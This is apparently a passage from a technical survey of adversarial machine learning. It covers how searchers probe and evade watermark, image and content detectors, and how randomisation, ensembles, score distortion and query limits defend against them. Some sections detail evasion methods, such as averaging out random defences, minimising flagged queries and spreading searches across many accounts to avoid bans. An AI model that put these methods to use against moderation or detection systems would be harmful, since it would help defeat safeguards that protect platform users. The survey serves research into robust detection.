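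The detector can draw new subsets for every query, but the median of 500 subsets changes little from one draw to the next. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the median, which ignores a few extreme coefficients. Fixed secret subsets might work almost as well against this attack. The experiments did not include a search that slightly changes every coefficient, like the noise snakes of Craver and colleagues, which would affect all the subsets at once.

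El Choubassi and Moulin (2006), in *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness*, proposed another randomised detector and found that its resistance to probing reduced its detection performance. Their later paper, *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, gives figures for a closely related tradeoff. A watermark detector makes the fewest errors when it uses an accurate statistical model of ordinary pictures. The owner can deliberately use a slightly wrong model, as El Choubassi and Moulin had also done when designing randomised detectors. The score then responds less sharply to each part of the watermark, so the searcher learns less from each measurement.

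With n coefficients, the average of the detector's miss and false-alarm probabilities is at most e^(−nβ), where β measures the detector's quality. The searcher's gain is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much can be learned about an unknown quantity from each measurement. The table below shows how β and the Fisher information changed in one worked example, and its third column applies the formula to 1,000 coefficients.

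| Detector's model of pictures | β | Highest chance of error | Searcher's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.00699 | 0.092% | 3,183 |
| Slightly wrong | 0.00693 | 0.098% | 1,204 |
| More wrong | 0.00658 | 0.139% | 411 |

In the last row, the limit on errors is about one and a half times as high as in the first, and the searcher needs nearly eight times as many measurements for the same accuracy. The owner gains only a delay, because the searcher can still estimate the watermark as precisely as they like by taking more measurements.

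### Averaging the noise away

When a detector makes a fresh random choice for each query, a searcher can submit the same input many times and count the flags. If the true flag rate is p, the rate observed in n repeats has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.5/√n when p is close to one half. To distinguish a rate of 55% from 50% by two standard errors, the searcher needs

0.05 = 2 × 0.5/√n,

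so n = 400. Distinguishing 51% from 50% takes 10,000 repeats, because a gap one fifth as large needs 25 times as many.

Suppose the owner of the 3a + b filter, which flags an input when the total is at least 10, adds a new random number to the total for each query. The number is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A searcher who finds the boundary by halving now has to repeat each query until the flag rate is clearly above or below 50%.

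| Step | 3a + b | Flag rate | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.3% | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 84% | 5 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 31% | 23 |
| 4 | 10.25 | 60% | 99 |
| 5 | 9.875 | 45% | 400 |
| 6 | 10.063 | 52.5% | 1,600 |
| 7 | 9.969 | 48.8% | 6,400 |
| 8 | 10.016 | 50.6% | 26,000 |
| 9 | 9.992 | 49.7% | 103,000 |

All nine steps take about 137,000 queries instead of nine, although a searcher who knew the shape of the noise could avoid many of them by fitting a curve to the flag rates. The first five steps take only about 530. A spammer could stop even earlier, since an input with a total of 8 gets past the filter 98% of the time. The noise mainly hurts searchers who need a precise measurement, like those who wanted the smallest change to a watermarked picture. It also affects ordinary users, because the filter used to let through every input with a total of 9 and now flags 16% of them.

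Noise can even help a searcher who has no flagged input to start from. Inputs with totals of 7.5 and 8 are never flagged without noise, but with it they are flagged 0.6% and 2.3% of the time. By testing each input enough times, the searcher can use its flag rate as a score to tell which one is closer to the boundary.

Searchers may also add their own randomness. In El Choubassi and Moulin's model, the attacker starts each halving search from a random point, so that rounding errors differ between measurements and partly cancel when averaged.

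### Using the same coin for the same input

The owner can fix the random choice for each input, so that a searcher who submits the same input 400 times gets the same answer 400 times and learns nothing from the repeats. For example, the detector can compute the choice from the input and a secret key, much as a protected Bloom filter uses a key to compute scrambled addresses.

The drawback is that every error the searcher finds is permanent. If the toss for x comes up heads, detector A answers every time and x always sets off a false alarm. Suppose A has 1,000 false alarms and B has 1,000 different ones. With fixed tosses, about 1,000 of these 2,000 inputs will always cause a false alarm and the rest never will. A searcher who knows the 2,000 inputs needs to test only about two to find one that works, and can then reuse it indefinitely.

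A searcher's preference between fixed and fresh randomness depends on their aim. Someone who wants to test a picture in private and later plant it on a victim's phone would prefer fixed randomness, because a picture that set off the detector in testing is certain to do so again, whereas with fresh randomness it might not. Fresh randomness would be better for measuring the boundary precisely, because the searcher can average the results of repeated tests.

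The searcher can also get around fixed randomness by changing one unimportant pixel at a time. Each change produces a new input with a new coin toss, so the searcher can average over 400 near-copies instead of 400 repeats. The owner can prevent this by computing the toss from a coarse version of the input, so that near-copies share it. But then one bad toss gives the searcher a whole region of permanent errors instead of a single one.

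### Mixing classifiers

In the opening example, the searcher could use only x or y. Image classifiers are harder to analyse because the searcher can make any small change to any picture. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a game. The owner chooses a classifier, and the searcher then changes each picture by up to a fixed amount, with a small penalty for each change.

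They proved that for any fixed classifier, a different classifier would do better against the best attack on the first. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs. The attacker gains nothing by changing pictures far from the boundary, so the best attack moves only the nearby ones across it. This leaves no cats in the strip on the cat side of the boundary, only the few dogs that the classifier already got wrong. The owner would then do better to label the whole strip "dog". But that moves the boundary, so the attacker changes the attack, and the owner has a reason to change the classifier again.

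Pinot and colleagues also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. They built a mixture of two, using boosting to train the second to compensate for the first's weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the mixture classified 55% of pictures correctly under a strong gradient attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks. Under another attack, the figures were 53% and 35%.

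Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the gradient test had overstated the mixture's robustness. A gradient search needs one direction to follow, and the test had used the average direction over the two classifiers, which can fool neither of them even when each can be fooled separately. Suppose a picture starts at the point (0, 0) and the attacker can move it a distance of 1. The first classifier gets it wrong if the first coordinate reaches 0.8, and the second gets it wrong if the second coordinate does. Moving along either axis fools one classifier, so the attack works half the time. Moving in the average direction ends at about (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither, so the test records the picture as safe.

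If the two classifiers' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, they can cancel out and leave the search with no direction to follow. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that some training methods make classifiers' gradients less similar, which can improve the test result without making the mixture any harder to fool.

Their own attack takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the owner uses most often. For each classifier, it adds a step designed to fool that classifier, and keeps the step unless the mixture becomes more accurate overall. Against this attack, the mixtures did worse than a single classifier trained to resist attacks on all five network designs in the main comparison.

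This is consistent with the theorem, which proves that a better mixture exists but not that any particular training method will find it. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that randomised mixtures need better training methods. Both papers assume an attacker with full access to the classifiers, who can calculate the mixture's average answer directly and so needs no extra queries to average out the noise.

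### Disturbing the scores

Several defences from 2026 leave the classifier's decision alone and distort only the scores it returns. The aim is to mislead a hill-climbing search.

*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all of a classifier's raw scores by a random number m, drawn afresh for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. The highest score stays highest, so the label never changes. If the classifier's confidence in two classes is pᵢ and pⱼ, the ratio between them becomes

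(pᵢ/pⱼ)^m.

Suppose there are only two classes and the top one has a confidence of 80%. With m = 0.5, the searcher sees 67%. They then find a change that lowers the true confidence to 75%, but if m is 3 on that query, they see 96% and discard the useful change.

In tests with up to 10,000 queries per picture, random scaling by up to 1,000 cut the success rate of Square Attack, a strong hill-climbing method, from 100% to 43% on a CIFAR-10 classifier and to 49% on an ImageNet classifier. Adding random noise to the input left the attack's success rate at 79–90% on the CIFAR-10 classifier and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points. Random scaling didn't affect accuracy, but it raised the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%.

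Averaging repeated queries at each step removed much of the protection. Square Attack succeeded on 36–40% of pictures with one query per step, 43–55% with ten, and 72–74% with a hundred, though the last figure comes from a different sample. Giving an ordinary search 10,000 queries instead of 1,000 raised its success rate by only about two to five percentage points.

A searcher who sees three or more scores may not need to average. Multiplying every raw score by m multiplies the differences between them by m too, so the ratio of two differences stays the same. If the top score leads the second by 3 and the third by 6, the ratio is one half for any m. The searcher can calculate this ratio from the returned confidences, unless rounding has turned the small ones into zeros. They can then try to push the ratio towards zero, where the top two scores are equal. A detector with a single score has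 no such ratio.

Other defences mislead the search with a fixed rule. Adversarial Attack on Attackers, from 2022, makes some improvements look like setbacks. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, beat it with a search that switches direction whenever it gets stuck. The search cut one classifier's accuracy under attack from 79.9% to 17.5% when the defence reversed the direction throughout each part of the score range. With a later version that mixed true and reversed directions, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

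Their own defence changes the reported gap between the top two scores, which a searcher wants to shrink. It divides the possible gaps into narrow, alternating ranges. In one range, a smaller true gap produces a smaller reported gap, and in the next it produces a larger one. The searcher can't tell which kind of range they are in, so they can't tell from the reported gap whether the true gap is shrinking.

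Fu and colleagues also tested a version that chooses between the two rules at random for each query. They say it is easier to bypass, probably because an attacker can average the results of repeated queries. With their settings, the reported gap rises by 0.7 for each unit of true gap under one rule and falls by 0.3 under the other. The average over many repeats therefore rises by 0.2 per unit, in the same direction as the true gap. The random and fixed versions did about equally well in their tests, but none of the four search tactics averaged repeated queries. Averaging over near-copies might also work against the fixed version, if the copies' true gaps are spread over several strips.

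Simulated annealing was the most effective tactic against the fixed version. It sometimes accepts a change that looks worse, to escape a dead end. The table shows the share of pictures that three ImageNet classifiers still labelled correctly after up to 2,500 queries each.

| Defence and search tactic | WideResNet | RegNet | MaxViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, ordinary search | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
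| No defence, simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.5% | 78.0% |
| Dashed lines, ordinary search | 72.3% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Dashed lines, simulated annealing | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

Fu and colleagues treat the last row as the worst case for their defence, and it is better than the worst case for any rival defence they tested. But simulated annealing was also a weak attack on the undefended classifiers, and the defence added only three to five percentage points against it. The defence mainly made the fast search useless and forced the attacker to use a slow one. A better adaptive search, or more queries, might lower the figures in the last row considerably.

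*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* also uses a fixed rule, but one that sets the distortion separately for each input. The defence uses the classifier's gradient to calculate which small change to the returned scores will mislead a searcher most. Repeating a query returns the same misleading scores, so averaging doesn't remove the error.

This defence cut Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 classifier from 99% to 31%, while random scaling cut it to 47%. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, it cut the rate from 98% to 34%, but the 2022 defence cut it further, to 27%. When attackers of ViT-B/16 could choose the better of two adaptive methods, one based on averaging and the other on switching direction, they succeeded on 30% of pictures with this defence, 36% with random scaling and 41% with the 2022 defence.

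The defence adds about 15% to the time for each query and distorts the scores more than rival defences do. The tests also allowed at most 1,000 queries per picture. In ten searches examined more closely, the direction estimated from the scores was on average about 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. With an error of that size, a searcher who tries small random steps would misjudge about 15% of the steps. Judging the other 85% correctly should still allow some progress, so the defence might protect less well against searches that are allowed more queries.

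Distorted scores can also hinder a searcher who trains a copy of the detector and searches against the copy. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) altered a classifier's scores without changing any labels, and copies trained on those scores lost 13 to 30 percentage points of accuracy. Copies trained on the labels alone were unaffected.

None of these score defences changes the label, so they don't protect against a search that uses only labels. They are useful mainly for classifiers whose users need to see scores. If a detector only has to return "flagged" or "not flagged", its owner can more simply withhold the scores.

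## Combining several detectors

An owner with several detectors can run all of them on every input and combine their answers, instead of picking one at random for each query. A searcher then has to fool the group rather than a single detector. How much harder that is depends on how often the detectors make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose k detectors each have a false alarm rate of p and a miss rate of q, and their errors are independent. If the owner flags an input only when every detector flags it, the false alarm rate is p^k and the miss rate is 1 − (1 − q)^k. If a flag from any one detector is enough, the false alarm rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k and the miss rate is q^k. The table shows the results for three detectors with p = 1% and q = 5%.

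| Rule | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 5% |
| All three must flag | 0.0001% | 14.3% |
| At least two must flag | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Any one may flag | 3.0% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three detectors to flag an input cuts false alarms to one in a million but almost triples the misses. A majority vote reduces both. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if each classifier is right more often than not and an attack fools each one independently, the chance that the attack fools the majority falls exponentially as the group grows.

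An owner who flags an input when any of k detectors does can keep the total false alarm rate at or below a limit α by tightening each detector's threshold until its own false alarm rate is α/k. This works even if the errors aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) did this with five detectors that recognise queries sent to check whether someone has tampered with a hosted model. They set a total limit of 5%, or 1% per detector. Independent errors would have given a total of 4.9%, but the measured rate averaged 3.3%, probably because the detectors often raised false alarms on the same inputs. The stricter thresholds also make each detector miss more of the inputs it should flag.

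Requiring all three detectors to flag an input raises a blind searcher's average search from 100 tries to a million. This helps much less if the owner reveals each detector's result separately, because the searcher may be able to satisfy the detectors one at a time, like the four lines of the fake square. The owner should therefore return only the combined result.

### When detectors make the same mistakes

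Suppose each of the three detectors still has a false alarm rate of 1%, but one input in a thousand falsely sets off all three. Even if their other errors are independent, requiring all three to flag an input gives a false alarm rate of just over 1 in 1,000, about a thousand times the rate in the table. Adding a hundred detectors with the same blind spot would not bring it below 1 in 1,000. A blind search needs about 1,000 tries to land in the blind spot, but someone who already knows an input there needs only one.

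Detectors share a blind spot when they share whatever causes the error. If three square detectors all receive only the picture, none of them can distinguish four lines that happen to form a square from a real square, however different their designs are. Training data can have the same effect. If the training pictures with a central square also tend to have more long lines near the centre, several detectors trained on that data may all learn to treat long central lines as a sign of a square, and will then raise false alarms on the same pictures.

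Shared errors also let an input found by searching against one detector fool another, an effect researchers call transfer. The evolved fingerprints described earlier transferred weakly, doing somewhat better than chance on matchers the search had not used.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured transfer between 60 detectors of manipulated faces. The detectors came from combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (earlier training on a different task) and five training sets. The researchers altered 2,000 manipulated pictures to fool each detector in turn, changing each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. They then tried the altered pictures on the other 59 detectors.

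They used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attack methods, and CW-EOT, an attack that looks for changes that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise. Both fooled the detector they were aimed at more than 99% of the time on average. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7% of the time and CW-EOT 20%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was when the two detectors had something in common.

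| What the detectors shared | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22 | 13 |
| Pretraining | 9 | 21 |
| Training data | 3 | 19 |
| Broad family of design | 4 | 7 |

Three different networks may still share many errors if they are trained on the same data or start from the same pretrained network.

The averages also understate the danger to any one detector, because an attacker can try changes made against many others. Mamede and colleagues found that at least one altered version of a picture fooled the target 64% of the time, excluding versions made against detectors with the same design or with all of the target's training data. An attacker might have to submit up to 80 versions to achieve this, since they wouldn't know in advance which would work. The figure also doesn't measure how often a single version fools several detectors at once, which an attacker needs to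 defeat a vote among them.

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) came closer to that case in *RAID*, with seven detectors of AI-generated images. They altered real pictures to look generated and generated ones to look real, so the attack caused both false alarms and misses. They measured success by the fall in each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a random generated picture a higher score than a random real one. For a detector that starts out nearly perfect, a fall of 50% means it does no better than chance, and a fall of 100% means it scores every real picture higher than every generated one.

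Three of the detectors used CLIP, a pretrained image model. Changes aimed at one of these cut the AUROC of the other two by 78–95%, but that of two detectors with an older kind of network by at most 5.5%. Every attack on a single detector left at least one of the other six almost unaffected, but a varied group can still be vulnerable. When the researchers searched for changes that fooled six detectors together, those changes also cut the seventh's AUROC by 55–98%, although the search hadn't used it. The changes were up to 16 brightness levels, large enough that the researchers don't call them invisible.

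The attack was less effective on detectors outside the group, but changes aimed at all seven still cut AUROC by 20–81% on five detectors trained by other teams. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) also reports that attacks on one detector of generated images carry over to detectors with different training data or methods.

A searcher can also train a substitute to resemble the target detector. Quiring and colleagues did this with Broken Arrows, the watermark from the second BOWS contest. They trained a neural network on 40,000 pictures, half of them watermarked, then followed the network's gradient to remove the watermark from 250 others. They checked each result with the real detector and kept going if the watermark was still there. This worked on all 250 pictures, whose quality averaged about 39 decibels. The network had a completely different design from the detector, but its boundary was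 similar enough to guide the search.

### A watermark detector that checks for plausible pictures

Detectors may share fewer errors if they look for different things. Quiring and colleagues tested this by adding a second check to a simple watermark detector. The check compares an input with ordinary variations of the watermarked picture, such as brighter, noisier or more compressed copies. If the input is too far from all of them, the detector gives a random answer.

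Many attacks on watermarks query the detector with pictures that are clearly not ordinary copies. They may set large areas to a constant value or move in random directions until they reach the boundary. With the check in place, the answers to such queries are random, so an attacker can no longer find the boundary by halving the distance.

Without the check, a strong sensitivity attack removed the watermark from all 50 test pictures. The check cut that to 6% at the two loosest settings and to zero at the stricter ones. Two of the stricter settings also accepted every harmless variation in the test, but the strictest rejected 4.5%.

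Quiring and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to the check. A searcher who knew about the check could try probing only with plausible pictures, for example by making small changes to brightness and noise. Random answers are also a poor choice for an owner worried about false alarms, because if the two answers are equally likely, half of all nonsense pictures will set off the detector.

### Combinations of weak defences

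In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combined defences for image classifiers using attacks adapted to them, assuming that the attacker knew every detail of each defence.

One defence used three detectors that other researchers had developed separately to recognise pictures altered to fool a classifier. Any of the three could flag a picture. To search against all of them at once, He and colleagues merged the classifier and the detectors into a single classifier with an extra class, "altered". If D is the highest of the three detectors' scores, and is positive when at least one of them flags, the extra class gets the score

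(D + 1) × (the classifier's highest score for an ordinary class).

When any detector flags a picture, "altered" gets the highest score and becomes the output label. An ordinary gradient search for a wrong label other than "altered" therefore finds pictures that fool the classifier and get past all three detectors.

He and colleagues measured the size of a change by the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed to fool the classifier was 0.11 without the detectors and 0.18 with them. A change of 0.18 spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values shifts each one by less than one brightness level out of 255.

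They then made pictures to fool each detector separately and tried them on the other two.

| Pictures made to fool the detector that examines | Share that also fooled the pixel detector | Share that also fooled the inner-layer detector | Share that also fooled the final-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pixels | – | 43% | 96% |
| The classifier's inner layers | 51% | – | 92% |
| The classifier's final hidden layer | 21% | 18% | – |

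He and colleagues say this transfer is one reason the combination was so weak. The final-layer detector added very little, because almost every input that fooled either of the others fooled it too.

Another of the defences, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original picture, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours, and flags the picture if the answers differ too much. It had a reported accuracy of 99.74% on MNIST digits against attacks that ignored the defence. An attack adapted to the defence succeeded on every picture, but needed an average change of 4.76, compared with 1.38 for an undefended classifier and 3.86 for one that only reduced the colours. On CIFAR-10, it needed a smaller change to beat the combination (0.60) than to beat colour reduction alone (0.95).

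The remaining defence combined one general classifier with specialists that each covered only some digits. The attack made every relevant classifier choose the same wrong digit, with an average change of 2.50.

The combinations made the attacker's task harder, and feature squeezing more than tripled the change needed on MNIST. But the search still succeeded, and most of the combined defences in these tests were only slightly stronger than their best component, or weaker than it.

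### An ensemble inside one network

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a more elaborate combination in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). A single network receives several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions. Small classifiers attached to several of its layers each score every possible label, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax first adjusts the scores so that no layer or label can dominate through one very high score, then takes the third-highest score for each label. This is meant to prevent an attack from succeeding by fooling only one or two layers.

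Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and searched for changes of up to 8 brightness levels that would make it mislabel pictures. The table shows the share of 100 pictures that the defence still labelled correctly as the search improved. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

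| Search | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original tests | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Longer gradient search | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, but with CrossMax replaced by an average during the search | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, also averaging over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Much of the defence's apparent strength came from hiding the gradient. The noise and CrossMax made the score jump so sharply that a gradient search got stuck. Replacing CrossMax with a simple average gave the search a smoother score, and many of the pictures it found also fooled the original defence.

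A check on the original test could have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every picture had a wrongly labelled picture close by, then ran the original attack. The attack found the error for only 60% of pictures, so failing to find errors with it doesn't show that a defence has few.

The first version of the attackers' report put the defence's accuracy near zero, but Fort found a bug that had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) says the changes exceeded the limit by up to 20 times and argues that the defence's remaining robustness under correct attacks is "non-trivial". It adds that some of the pictures that fool the defence also look like the wrong object to people, so not every misclassification is a clear error.

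### Ensembles from 2025 and 2026

Many newer methods try to give the members of a group different weaknesses. The two main approaches, according to *Learning from Peers* (2025), are to make the members' outputs more varied and to make attacks transfer less well between them. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists several training methods of the second kind. Some of these push the members' gradients apart, which can improve a test result without making the group harder to fool, as Dbouk and Shanbhag warned about random mixtures.

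*AdROD* (2026) applies an ensemble to object detection in self-driving cars. Keeping every object that any member reported gave the most protection against attacks, but larger ensembles also reported more objects that weren't there, as expected when one member's report is enough. Varying both the members' weights and how they process an image worked much better than varying either alone.

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) report one of the larger improvements in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. They train ten classifiers on different subsets of an input's features and combine the answers of about a third of them, chosen at random for each query. The attack, a version of the yes-or-no search by Nelson and colleagues described in an earlier section, always succeeded against a single classifier but only 32% of the time against the ensemble.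 The ensemble was also slightly more accurate on ordinary inputs. Without the random choice, the attack succeeded 36% of the time, so that choice accounted for only a small part of the benefit.

But the test used only 600 artificial data points with ten features each, and the attack wasn't designed to get around the defence. A searcher who repeated each query to average out the random choice might do much better.

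*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) compares defences for network intrusion detectors. The strongest was an ensemble trained on attacked examples, but the attacks came from searches against other models, so the experiment didn't test what a searcher could do by querying the ensemble itself. Unlike the work of He and Zhang and their colleagues, none of these results includes figures for an ensemble before and after a search adapted to it.

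### Why detecting altered inputs is almost as hard as classifying them

The detectors that He and colleagues tested flag altered pictures so that a classifier can refuse to label them. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered pictures is closely linked to labelling them correctly if computing time is unlimited, even though detection seems easier.

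Consider a classifier with such a detector attached, and call the pair robust at distance ε for a picture x if it meets two conditions. It must label x correctly without flagging it, and it must either flag or correctly label every picture within ε of x. Tramèr uses this pair to build a classifier that never refuses to answer and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an altered picture z, the new classifier works as follows:

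1. Run the pair on z. If it doesn't flag z, return its label.
2. If it does flag z, search all the pictures within ε/2 of z for one that it doesn't flag, and return the label of that picture.

Suppose someone made z by changing x by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 will always find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the pair doesn't flag it. The search might find a different picture, but that picture is also within ε/2 of z, so it is within ε of x. Every unflagged picture within that distance has the correct label, so the answer is right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

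A group of detectors with a fixed voting rule acts as one detector, so the theorem covers combinations of any size. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. A detector may therefore withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors by comparing each one's claimed accuracy at distance ε with that of the best known classifiers at ε/2. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector's reported results implied at least 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9. If so, a slow classifier could reach 75% against changes of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached only 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known at the time, although none of the papers claimed this.

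The 12 include feature squeezing and the final-layer detector, both of which He and colleagues had already beaten. Another is a detector for MNIST digits with a claimed accuracy of at least 74% against changes of up to 8.9. A change of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Their results may have been accurate for those attacks and implausible only as claims about every possible attack.

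The theorem doesn't prove that the claims were false, because a detector could be as good as its developers claimed even if the classifier it implies is far too slow to use. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture could change by at most one brightness level, step 2 might have to search about 10^1,466 pictures. The claims are implausible only if slow classifiers can't be much more robust than fast ones, which nobody has proved for ordinary pictures.

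Tramèr thinks extra computing time probably wouldn't help much. Training on attacked pictures can already produce a classifier that gets every CIFAR-10 training picture right under attack but does much worse on new pictures. This suggests a shortage of data rather than computing power, and the slow classifier uses no more data than the detector. But researchers have constructed artificial problems in which a lack of computing power limits robustness.

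Results for defences with mathematical guarantees match the theorem closely. The best guaranteed classifier in Tramèr's comparison correctly classified 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures under any change of up to 4 brightness levels. A guaranteed detector that runs at a practical speed reached 37% for changes of up to 8.

The theorem covers only inputs within a fixed distance of an ordinary input. It sets no limit on how well a detector could avoid false alarms on inputs farther away, such as the static that LeNet labelled as digits.

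## Limiting and monitoring the queries

An owner can also leave the detector as it is and make queries slower, more limited or riskier for the searcher. This doesn't fix any of the detector's errors, but a search that needs 10,000 queries will fail if the searcher can make only 100.

The simplest step is to return only "flagged" or "not flagged" instead of a score. This makes little difference to honest users who don't need the score, but it forces a searcher to use slower methods that work from the label alone. Those methods have become much faster, however. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, note that the first label-only attack on image classifiers needed over 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes. In their own tests, a later attack called RayS typically needed 328 queries to fool a photograph classifier with changes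 of 8 brightness levels out of 255.

Rate limits work best against long searches. The social network X allows each account 2,400 posts a day, so one account would need six weeks to make 100,000 queries but could make 328 in a day. If one random input in a million sets off a detector, a blind search from one account would take over a year on average. A searcher with about 420 accounts could do the same search in a day, so the limit mainly raises the number of accounts needed.

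### When a flag costs more than a query

Many sites punish users for flagged content. Debenedetti and colleagues cite Meta's rules, under which seven violations lead to a one-day ban on posting and ten lead to a 30-day ban. Further violations can close the account. Meanwhile, a Facebook user can put 1,000 harmless photos in a single album. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query on such sites costs a searcher 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. They define the cost of a search as

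cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number of those that the detector flags, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag.

Earlier attacks kept only the total number of queries, Q_total, low. In tests of five label-only attacks, the detector flagged at least half of each attack's queries, and as many as 84%. One reason is that binary search queries the midpoint of the range where the boundary might be, so about half the queries land on the flagged side. The searcher can instead start on the unflagged side and move towards the boundary in small steps, which draws only one flag. A compromise between flags and total queries is to take large steps until the first flag, go back one step, and continue in small steps until the second.

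Suppose a searcher is testing the filter that flags an input when 3a + b is at least 10. The searcher keeps b at 2 and wants to find the boundary between a = 0 and a = 4 to within 0.01. The last three columns give the total penalty if each query counts as 1 and a flag adds 1, 100 or 1,000.

| Method | Queries | Flags | Flag adds 1 | Flag adds 100 | Flag adds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 9 | 4 | 13 | 409 | 4,009 |
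| Steps of 0.2, then 0.01 | 21 | 2 | 23 | 221 | 2,021 |
| Steps of 0.01 | 267 | 1 | 268 | 367 | 1,267 |

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned four attacks along these lines and cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest cut was for an attack called OPT, whose flags fell from 4,975 to 686, but its unflagged queries rose about 350-fold. By comparison, one redesigned version of RayS cut its flags by more than half while making only 3.4 times as many unflagged queries, and another reduced both flagged and unflagged queries.

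Suppose a site closes an account after ten flags, and the searcher also opens a new account after every 2,400 queries instead of waiting for the next day. The table shows how many accounts each limit would require to disguise one picture, using typical query counts from the paper. With both limits in place, the searcher needs roughly the larger of the two numbers.

| Attack | Flags | All queries | Accounts, by flags | Accounts, by queries |
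|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 1,752 | 96 | 1 |
| HopSkipJump, small steps | 611 | 1.13 million | 62 | 473 |
| OPT | 4,975 | 9,731 | 498 | 5 |
| OPT, small steps | 686 | 1.67 million | 69 | 698 |
| OPT, large then small steps | 1,216 | 23,200 | 122 | 10 |
| RayS | 172 | 225 | 18 | 1 |
| RayS, small steps | 79 | 311 | 8 | 1 |

The RayS figures are for a commercial detector of explicit images, and the changes needed were large enough to see. The other figures are for a photograph classifier, where the picture's original label counts as a flag. A searcher using HopSkipJump would need more accounts to avoid flags, unless they could wait. The redesigned version would take about eight days with 62 accounts.

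*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) made the same criticism of the redesigned attacks and adapted four label-only attacks to any ratio between the costs of flagged and ordinary queries. The adapted attacks keep each query closer to the unflagged side when a flag costs more. For the same total cost, their changes to the picture were up to about 40% smaller in some settings, but the adaptation helped little when a flag cost only two to five times as much as an ordinary query.

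These savings may not be enough to keep a search hidden. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* points out that even a few hundred flagged queries would alert a defender. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest rating defences by how many flagged queries an attack makes before it succeeds.

All these attacks look for misses and start from a picture that the detector flags. A blind search for false alarms draws a flag only when it finds a possible one, so if the service closes an account after ten flags, the searcher could already have ten possible false alarms. Rate limits are more useful against that kind of search. A noise snake would use up accounts quickly because it grows by collecting flagged answers.

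### Detecting a search from its queries

The owner can also look for signs of a search across many queries. For watermark detectors, Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2014), in *Are you threatening me?*, proposed adding a metadetector, a second program that examines a batch of queries and decides whether someone is probing the detector. One version looks for an unusual number of queries close to the detector's boundary. Another looks for queries that lie on a straight line, as they do when a searcher repeatedly halves the distance between two pictures.

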